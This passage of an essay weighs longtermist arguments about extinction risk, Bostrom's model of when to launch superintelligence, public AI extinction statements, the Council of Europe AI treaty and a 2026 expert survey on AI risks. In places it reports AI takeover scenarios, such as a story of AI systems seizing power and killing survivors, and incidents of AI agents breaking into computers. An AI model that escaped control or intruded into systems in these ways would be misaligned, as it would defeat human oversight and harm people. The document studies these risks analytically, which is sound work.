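The assumption about births is uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill mention in a footnote that some writers expect the world's population to shrink indefinitely because richer societies have fewer children. If ten billion people were born this century and births halved every century after that, only twenty billion people would be born in total, and humanity would die out in a little over three thousand years. Preventing a sudden extinction would still save more future lives than present ones, but raising the birth rate would matter far more than in the base case.

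### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions the assumption that humanity will last for a very long time if it survives this century. Many people who want more effort to reduce existential risk also think the risk is high. Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and some AI experts give alarming figures for the risk from AI alone. Thorstad considers what would follow if the risk were equally high every century. For simplicity, he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction and gives every century the same value.

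If people get through this century, they have five chances in six of surviving the next one, 25 in 36 of surviving the next two, and so on. For a risk *r* in each century, the expected number of further centuries is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk of extinction stays at one in six per century, humanity's expected future is five centuries, which would contain 50 billion births. Cutting the risk by one in a million would save an expected 50,000 of those future lives, only six times the number of present lives it would save.

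In Thorstad's model, halving a 20 percent risk of extinction this century is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 percent risk, although one would expect preventing extinction to be worth more when the danger is greater. A greater risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future that survivors can expect. Suppose a policy removed this century's risk altogether. If the risk were one in six, the policy would raise the chance of surviving the century by one in six, and survivors could expect six centuries, including this one. If the risk were one in a thousand, it would raise that chance by one in a thousand, and survivors could expect a thousand centuries. In both cases the expected gain is one century, which is a great deal but far less than a million years.

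He also considers that later centuries might be worth more than this one because they have more people or better lives. If a century's value rose with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20 percent risk per century by a tenth in this century alone would be worth 4.5 times as much as this century. The same proportional cut to a 0.2 percent risk would be worth nearly 50,000 times as much. If every century were worth the same, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in all future centuries, which is far more than any present policy could guarantee, would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

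Longtermists' most promising reply is the "time of perils", the idea that risk is high now but will become very low if people survive the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a stage when a civilisation has enough technology to destroy itself but not yet enough wisdom to avoid doing so. If the risk stayed at one in six a century for two centuries and then fell to one in 10,000, a cut of one in a million would save 83 million later lives, nearly as many as in the original calculation. If the high risk lasted twenty centuries, the same cut would save about 3 million.

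Thorstad explains the difference with two patients. One has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will have a long and happy life if they survive. That patient ought to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. The other faces the same daily chance for a whole year. That patient will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the weekend, and would do better to enjoy the weekend.

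Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will be short enough and the safety afterwards good enough. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united, but Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population acted for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. For a country with 15 percent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Acting for everyone would help, but it would not reduce the risk by the factor of thousands that the argument requires.

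Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument with an economic model in which people who are already rich gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that new technology, not consumption, makes engineered diseases and advanced AI dangerous, and that safety research can create dangers too. For example, a machine for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. He leaves open the argument that AI might end the perils, for example by putting one capable authority in charge of every other risk.

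*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether a constant risk has to be so high. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity an expected 1,000 years. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this risk is at least ten times too high, which implies at least 10,000 years. For someone who finds 1,000 and 10,000 years equally credible, the expected future is their average, 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018 percent a year would give the same result, and that is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

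The reply also cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will last a billion years or that it will not. This seems the strongest answer to Thorstad, and a small sum shows why. Give a 99 percent chance to his constant risk of one in six and only a 1 percent chance to a safe million years. The cut of one in a million then saves

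(0.99 × 50,000) + (0.01 × 100 million) ≈ 1.05 million later lives

That is still more than 120 times the number of present lives, and nearly all of it comes from the scenario that is probably false. Thorstad has lowered the ratio from 12,000 to 120, which matters when a government is choosing between policies, but he has not shown that later lives count for little. However, nobody knows how to measure that 1 percent probability, and setting it at one in 100,000 would lower the ratio to about six.

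Greaves and MacAskill admit that their case may depend on how one treats very small probabilities of enormous gains. Some people refuse to let such probabilities govern their choices, since a large enough promised reward could then justify acting on almost any outlandish story. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common errors might reduce the value of preventing extinction enough to threaten the moral case for prioritizing it.

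### Discounting

Economists discount future benefits partly because later people may be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That does not make their lives less valuable. Another reason is that the future may never arrive, but the calculation already includes this in the risk of extinction. The remaining reason is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later.

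Even a low rate of pure time preference greatly reduces the result. If lives count 1 percent less for each year of delay, a million years with 100 million births a year are worth as much as ten billion births today, and the ratio of later to present lives falls to 1.2. At 3 percent, the later lives count for less than the present ones, and the total would be almost the same whether humanity lasted a thousand years or a billion.

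In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley reject discounting future lives because they hold that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, preventing one death today would be worth more than preventing 20,000 similar deaths a thousand years from now, and it is hard to see why those people deserve so little concern. Under the Maastricht Principles, that would be discrimination. One can still think that parents may care more about their own children than about distant descendants, but that is a reason for particular people to be partial, and it does not weaken at a steady rate each year.

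Thorstad's argument may make this dispute less important. People who find the longtermist conclusion too demanding sometimes discount future lives to avoid it. But if the risk of extinction stays high, as he thinks it may, the far future has less expected value even if a life in the year 3000 counts as much as one today.

### Whose well-being counts

The sums so far count the lives that extinction would prevent as losses. On a strict person-affecting view, only people who would exist whether or not extinction happens can lose anything, so the 100 million is no longer counted and only the 8,300 remains. That remaining figure depends slightly on when the catastrophe happens. If it came in fifty years, many of its victims would be people not yet born, who would exist in either case and would lose years of life just as we would.

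If a moderate person-affecting view gives each later life one-hundredth of the weight of a present life, the later lives together still count about 120 times as much as the present ones. The loss of later lives equals the loss of present ones only if the weight is as low as 1 in 12,000. Someone who holds such a view may therefore agree with longtermists about extinction but disagree with them about how much one extra child matters.

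Schubert and colleagues asked people in the United States whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint.

The total view adds up everyone's well-being in full, while critical-level views first subtract a fixed amount from each life. On the scale from the depletion case, suppose later people average 60 points and the critical level is 40. Each of the 100 million lives contributes 20 points instead of 60, so the loss of later lives is a third as large as on the total view. The years that people now alive would lose keep their full value, because these people exist with or without extinction and the same amount is subtracted either way.

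A critical-level view gives longtermism much less support if the future is mediocre. Suppose later people have lives worth having but average 35 points, which is below the critical level. Each of them then counts as a loss of 5 points. Preventing extinction preserves about 270,000 points for the 8,300 present people, if they would otherwise lose 40 years of lives that would have scored 60, but the later lives subtract 500 million. On these figures, preventing extinction would make the world much worse, because the large number of future people that makes extinction look so terrible on the total view now counts against survival. On the total view, this happens only if the average life is worse than nothing.

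An average hides miserable lives, which matter separately to anyone who accepts the asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones. The usual defence is that a miserable child has a complaint against whoever created it, while a happy child who never exists has none. The asymmetry also matches the common belief that a couple should not conceive a child who would live only in agony but need not conceive one who would be happy.

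If the asymmetry holds strictly, even a future with very few miserable people can make survival worse than extinction. If one in a thousand of the 100 million later people has a life at −20 points, those 100,000 miserable lives subtract two million points, while the happy lives add nothing. The present people's 270,000 points are too few to offset this loss. Preventing extinction would be an improvement only if fewer than about one later life in 7,000 were miserable.

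Defenders of the asymmetry can soften this result by saying that happy lives may outweigh miserable ones even if a happy life on its own is no reason to create anybody. But it is hard to explain why something with no value of its own can make up for something bad. The total view avoids this problem, but it implies that a couple who could have had another happy child have failed to do some good, and it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Every way of counting later lives has a drawback of this kind, so one should not treat the ratio of 12,000 as a measurement.

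The case for longtermism does not depend entirely on preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill also consider choices between futures in which humanity survives, such as a lasting good society and a lasting bad one. These choices matter even to someone who thinks adding happy people is neutral. They matter less on a strict person-affecting view, because they would change who is born, which raises the non-identity problem again.

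### Superintelligence for people alive now

Leaving out future lives seems likely to make extinction a smaller concern, and the effect can be greater when the possible cause of extinction could also save lives. Bostrom's earlier papers did much to put future people at the centre of the subject, but he deliberately leaves them out of his 2026 working paper. He asks when creating superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would be best for people alive today.

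Bostrom compares this to surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from illnesses and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone might face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give an expected life of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the machine immediately kills everyone, then launching it raises life expectancy when

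(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on how many years of life the promised medicine adds. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, the limit would be 33 percent.

The launch can usually be delayed, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while researchers make the machine safer. Waiting lowers the chance that it kills everyone, but people go on dying in the meantime. By his formula, if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent. If the chance starts at 50 percent, the delay is a little over nine years, and if it starts at 20 percent, about eight months.

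In his calculation, the best delay is longer if people care less about distant years of life, or would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. It is usually shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if society gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose. He recommends moving quickly until the technology is available and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before full use, because researchers could learn most about its safety by studying the actual system.

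The average life expectancy in the simple model does not show how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom writes in a footnote that one can treat the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the other 4 percent 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 56. Someone who starts from the right to life would object that the people killed had not agreed to this and did not benefit from the survivors' extra centuries. Bostrom's later models partly account for distribution, but they still add up gains and losses across people in a way that the rights conception does not allow.

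In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring haste in developing AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so haste is supposed to serve his interests, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom would probably reply that his paper does not support any particular policy, since badly designed attempts to speed up or slow down AI have many other effects. That is a fair limit on a theoretical model, though his closing slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", sounds like advice.

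Counting later lives would reverse the advice. A one-year delay means about 62 million deaths, and if each victim would otherwise have had 1,400 years, about 87 billion years of life are lost. The hundred trillion later lives in the earthbound scenario add up to 7,300 trillion years. A one-year delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 80,000. In Bostrom's example, where the best time to launch is when the risk is 19 percent, one more year of research would still reduce that risk by nearly two percentage points.

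In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong thread discussing the paper, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom writes that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would accept all things considered. He regards it as one possible part of a more complex ethics, perhaps one voice in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to find out what it implies on its own.

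## An extinction statement and a human rights treaty on AI

If AI killed everyone, it would cause more deaths than any disaster in history, even if future lives are given no weight. Yet not every list of AI risks includes extinction. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists, executives and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. A year later, the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI that does not contain the word "extinction". The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights.

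### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* and collected the signatures. The statement calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The first signatories listed are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign.

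The sentence is short because it was meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts were concerned about the most severe risks of AI. The Center thought that people found these concerns difficult to voice, and it wanted to make this easier. Each signatory could then speak up without seeming eccentric. A longer text would probably have had fewer signatures, because people who fear extinction by AI disagree about how it might happen, how soon and what to do about it.

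The one-sentence statement includes no probability or date and doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone. It also gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so people can sign it whether or not they care about the loss of future lives. A 1 percent chance of extinction would mean 83 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is enough on its own to justify making it a global priority.

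The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war mixes dangers of very different sizes. Most pandemics leave nearly everyone alive, and even a large nuclear war might leave survivors who could have children. The statement calls all of these "societal-scale" risks, which obscures the difference between Parfit's two wars. The press release went further, with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only about priority, and two dangers can deserve equal priority when one is smaller but more neglected.

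The statement achieved its purpose. Druzin and colleagues note that Oliver Dowden, then the British deputy prime minister, repeated its wording to the UN General Assembly in September 2023. Bryan Druzin had signed the statement himself. In January 2024 António Guterres spoke in Davos of the "existential threat" from runaway AI development, and by 2026 the UN's human rights chief was using similar language. The Center for AI Safety now publishes the sentence under a blunter title, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

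The signatures are much weaker as evidence that AI could cause extinction. They show that well-informed people were worried, but not what had convinced them. Sceptics might also suspect the executives of trying to make their products sound powerful, though supporters might answer that companies seldom exaggerate the dangers of what they sell. Neither argument applies to most of the professors, who had less to gain.

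### What happened to the word "extinction"

In October 2025 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, went well beyond asking for priority with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable and the public clearly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents the statement as building on earlier open letters, including the Center's own.

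Extinction comes last in the introductory paragraph's list of concerns, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, lost dignity and control, and national security. The demand itself does not include it, which allowed people with quite different worries to sign on. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the supporters. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, also supported the demand. She feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity", according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put extinction first. He described the demand as a requirement for adequate safety measures, since the developers themselves thought their technology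 had a significant chance of causing human extinction.

The statements of 2026 mostly leave out the word "extinction". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". By one count in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development deliberately, if that became necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised them for not spelling out the existential threat, because this let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

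In September 2026 the warnings again became more explicit, but governments did not repeat them. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* (The Straits Times) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10 percent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

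Less than two weeks later, leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites warnings from scientists and executives and mentions AI systems that had broken into real computers, but it describes the risks as "to safety and security". The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify that countries follow them. The United States and China did not join the appeal.

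On 3 October a group of online creators launched Team Human, which demands a global slowdown through international agreements. The statement people sign is about control. The only hint of extinction is on the campaign's website, *#TeamHuman*, which says AI could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity and "could also be the last".

These texts mention extinction less as their demands become more specific. That makes sense, because people can agree that companies should test their models without agreeing on what the tests might reveal. The wording of a statement is therefore a poor guide to what its signatories fear. "Loss of control", now the usual phrase, can refer to everyone's death, permanent rule by machines over living people, or a week of disruption at one company whose servers an AI system has entered.

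### Five ways for almost everyone to die

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists ways that AI might lead to omnicide. Andrew Critch works on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They use "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans, whether or not anybody intends it. The proposed international crime of omnicide, by contrast, requires intention.

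They first ask whether the disaster resulted from an intention to kill. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, they classify it by who had the intention: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one that matches. Following the legal doctrine of transferred intent, they count a disaster as intentional even if somebody meant to kill only a few people and the killing spread.

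Critch and Tsimerman's list covers every case because any killing is either intended or not. This makes it useful for checking whether a plan has a gap, but it provides no evidence that any of the five disasters is likely. Readers have only the stories illustrating each category to judge that by. Each story is a long chain of events, which is less likely than any single event in it, and vivid detail can make the chain seem more believable than it is. But Critch and Tsimerman present the stories as possibilities to avoid and give no probabilities.

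The intentional and unintentional categories also overlap. In the unintentional story, machines take over the economy and most people starve because farmland is worth more as a site for solar panels. When some people protest violently, robots kill them as pests. The story probably still counts as unintentional because hunger and pollution cause most of the deaths, but the robots' killings are intentional.

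Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. They explain that killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is "a conceptual or moral failing". Their list covers two of the four endings in the case of the last generation, the killing and the accident, but not the choice or the infertility. A chemical that made everyone sterile would therefore not count as omnicide, even though it would end humanity.

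By contrast, a war that killed 99 percent of people could be omnicide, even though the survivors might rebuild. The list is therefore more about mass death than extinction, and someone who cared only about people now alive could use it unchanged. Longtermists might object that it treats the loss of the last 1 percent as a minor matter, a view Parfit rejected.

Critch had helped write a different list two years earlier, when he and Russell sorted AI's risks to society by whether anyone intended harm. That scheme did not explicitly include omnicide, so the kind of list he produces evidently depends on the question.

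### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024. Druzin and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. States that join must ensure that activities involving an AI system, from its design to its retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

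The drafters were thinking mainly of harms that had already happened. In the preamble, states express concern about discrimination, threats to human dignity and individual autonomy, and governments that use AI for unlawful surveillance and censorship. The articles cover matters such as transparency, equality, privacy and reliability, and call for remedies for people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected. A typical victim might be a woman rejected by a hiring program because of her sex. She fits the ordinary conception of rights because she exists, can say what happened to her, and may be able to find out who was responsible.

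Druzin and colleagues found no law that deals directly with extinction by AI. They quote the treaty's official explanatory report, according to which the drafters deliberately kept the principles at "a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly. Such general principles can cover dangers that nobody had in mind. Each state has to identify, assess and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, with due attention to how severe and how probable the harm would be. Everyone's death would be the most severe possible harm to the right to life, so a government that took extinction by AI seriously would have to include it in its assessments, while one that thought the danger was science fiction could leave it out. The treaty has no procedure for deciding which of them is right.

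The clause closest to the 2025 statement, in Article 16, requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state can make this assessment and decide against a ban. The clause also covers uses of AI, while the 2025 campaigners want to prohibit development. A superintelligence that escaped during training might do its damage before anyone had used it.

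The treaty also excludes matters of national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights. That condition might prove important because, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it has become plausible to argue that a test inside a company can harm people outside it.

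Each state may either apply the treaty's own rules to private companies or address them through "other appropriate measures". The treaty binds only states that ratify it, so the United States is not bound by its September 2024 signature alone. China took no part in the drafting.

Critch and Tsimerman's stories offer a way to test how much of the danger such a treaty could address if every state ratified it and took it seriously.

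| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Could the convention apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over work and politics, farming stops and most people starve | Yes, while people still govern, because the steps before the famine weaken democracy and human autonomy |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a larger one until almost everyone is dead | Hardly, because national defence is excluded |
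| A company | A robotics firm at war with its government releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff | In principle, but a firm that is fighting its government will not obey its regulators |
| A small group | Terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds | Indirectly, through rules for the companies that sell the simulations |
| AI systems | An AI that runs social media steals a more capable one, and together they take power and later kill the survivors | Yes for the first system, which is in public use, but less clearly for the one still in a closed facility |

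The treaty best fits the slowest scenario, in which politicians come to rubber-stamp the advice of AI systems and people lose their say in government well before they lose their food. A government that enforced the treaty's rules on democratic processes and human oversight might interrupt this decline at that point, even if it never considered extinction. The treaty covers almost none of the drone war scenario, which could happen without an AI takeover and requires only automated weapons and nervous governments.

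None of this covers the loss of future lives, because the convention protects rights under existing law, and people who are never born have no such rights.

### Who is harmed, and who must act?

The two documents differ on more than whether extinction is present. The table sets out what a reader can infer from each.

| Question | Statement of 2023 | Convention of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Everyone alive, and perhaps the people who would have come later | Individuals whose rights an AI system affects, and democratic institutions |
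| Over what period? | At some unstated time, mainly through future systems | From now on, throughout the life of each system |
| On what evidence? | The judgement of the people who signed | Known abuses, together with each state's own assessment of risks |
| Who must act? | Nobody in particular | The states that ratify |

The difference in evidence explains much of the difference in form. Investigators can look for a pattern in a hiring program's rejections, which makes it possible to write rules and give people remedies. There are no past extinctions by AI to study, so the best available evidence is smaller incidents and experts' estimates. A treaty duty that depended on those estimates would vary with which expert was consulted.

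At a New York City Council hearing on AI risks on 5 October 2026, Coxon said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, which "could end in human extinction", according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know the probability of a catastrophe and did not think it mattered "whether it's 1% or 10% or 20% chance", because none of these was remotely acceptable. Dwyer said companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep the models under control.

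This is close to how human rights lawyers think about dangerous activities, where a risk above a certain level is a wrong in itself. On the welfare conception, the difference between a 1 and a 20 percent risk matters a great deal, because expected deaths rise from 83 million to 1.66 billion, not counting future lives. Dwyer's position is easier to turn into a rule, because an inspector can ask to see the case for safety without settling the odds. But a regulator still has to decide which chances are too small to matter. A company's promise to meet this standard also means little unless somebody outside the company judges the case.

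### Lists that contain both

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, superficially resembles the convention. Its purpose includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices that pose an "unacceptable risk" and imposes most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Druzin and colleagues read the Act as not addressing AI that escapes human control. It does require that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it safely, but Druzin and colleagues doubt that such a mechanism would always work.

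They do not discuss the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to public health, public security and society as a whole. The Act's recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the law without creating duties. One of them covers models that people cannot keep in line with human intentions, models that copy themselves, and models that help with chemical or biological weapons. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction affecting an entire city or community. That is far short of extinction, but the same precautions might help against both.

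A code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission went further in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A company that followed the code would have to examine several routes to extinction, including some that Critch and Tsimerman describe, but would not have to estimate how likely extinction is. Signing is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, refused to sign the code.

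California lawmakers had tried a more direct approach with a bill meant to reduce catastrophic harm from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", in the words of a legislative analysis that Druzin and colleagues quote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Laws rarely address systems that do not exist yet, but waiting until they exist could be too late. The EU avoided some of this difficulty by regulating models according to their current capabilities.

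Scientists and campaigners also combine the two kinds of risk. Critch and Tsimerman note that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, an evidence review led by Bengio, covers loss of control and AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks alongside many other concerns. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published during the UN General Assembly, three civil society groups call for limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. They begin with the old warning that AI could escape human control, then add that this is "not the only risk it poses" and name the manipulation of children and systematic violations of human rights.

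Governments can also take up both lists. The United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, a year after Dowden repeated the extinction sentence at the UN. It could support both without contradiction, though neither commits it to very much.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of the 2023 statement argued that the two lists did compete, because talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation, and that this would suit the companies responsible. The Center for AI Safety had tried to answer this in advance. In its press release, the Center said it was crucial to address the harms already felt around the world, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misuse, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks to deal with at the same time.

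Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, dealt with its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them.

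Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more. This is evidence against the idea that the two dangers compete for a fixed amount of attention.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a person can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time, and a regulator that hires five engineers to study loss of control has less money to hire others to study hiring software. Reading a few headlines also differs from living through several years in which extinction dominates the news. It would take a study of what legislators and regulators did after the warnings to show whether the distraction happens there.

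The laws so far give the critics only a little support. The Council of Europe and the EU both finished their texts about a year after the 2023 statement, and both kept discrimination, privacy and fundamental rights at the centre. But both negotiations had begun before the statement, so its influence might appear only in later laws. The leaders' appeal of September 2026 is perhaps a better test, since they wrote it during the loudest extinction warnings yet. It is almost entirely about controlling advanced models, and the only harms from AI systems it describes are the recent break-ins. The leaders don't mention discrimination or surveillance, although they ask for AI that complies with international law and for its benefits to be shared more fairly between countries.

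## The 2026 Delphi study of 272 AI experts

The campaigners and governments that have warned about AI each drew up their own list of risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on one scale. The risks ranged from discrimination to AI systems with goals of their own. Human extinction is not one of the 24. It could result from several of them, but it would get the same score on this scale as a little over a million deaths.

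### How the experts rated the risks

A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which experts see each other's answers and may revise their own. The method is supposed to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding a question, and to stop people from deferring to famous experts. The experts in this study came from 37 countries and answered in September, October and November 2025. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's ratings and each other's anonymous comments. All but 58 completed every round.

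The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. An expert who gave 80 points to level 3 and 20 points to level 5 would have rated the risk's severity at 3.4.

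Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies. The table gives the five risks with the highest severity under business as usual.

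| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance of catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

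"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, attack computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from criminals, a system's own goals or a malfunction. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems.

The five severity scores differ by only 0.05, so their order means little. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5 percent. Adding these percentages together could count the same disaster more than once. For example, if AI helped terrorists make a virus, the outbreak would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

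Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to choose up to three risks, from all 24, that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization (23.5), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6). Picking three at random would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so the panel was far from agreed. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity, perhaps because people worried about risks outside their own field, which they had not been allowed to rate.

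The risk closest to most extinction warnings, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", is in neither top five. The experts put its chance of causing catastrophic harm at about 17 percent under business as usual and 9 percent with mitigations. Some experts who feared extinction may have counted their concern under dangerous capabilities instead, since the definition of that risk mentions systems with the wrong goals.

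### A scale that stops at a million deaths

The severity scale has ten columns, each for a different kind of harm. Three of them are enough to see how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor inconveniences at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Severe restrictions on thousands of people |
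| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread violations affecting thousands |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Near-total suppression of rights, for up to millions of people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion or more | Abolition of rights, or a human rights catastrophe across continents |

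The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, democratic norms and privacy. The single score therefore combines all three conceptions of harm. Deaths and money are the usual measures under the welfare conception. The columns on rights and privacy reflect the rights conception, and the one on differential treatment is close to the justice conception, although it compares social groups instead of generations. To use one scale, Saeri and colleagues had to treat a loss of $100 billion as equal to the abolition of rights across continents. A human rights lawyer would probably reject that comparison.

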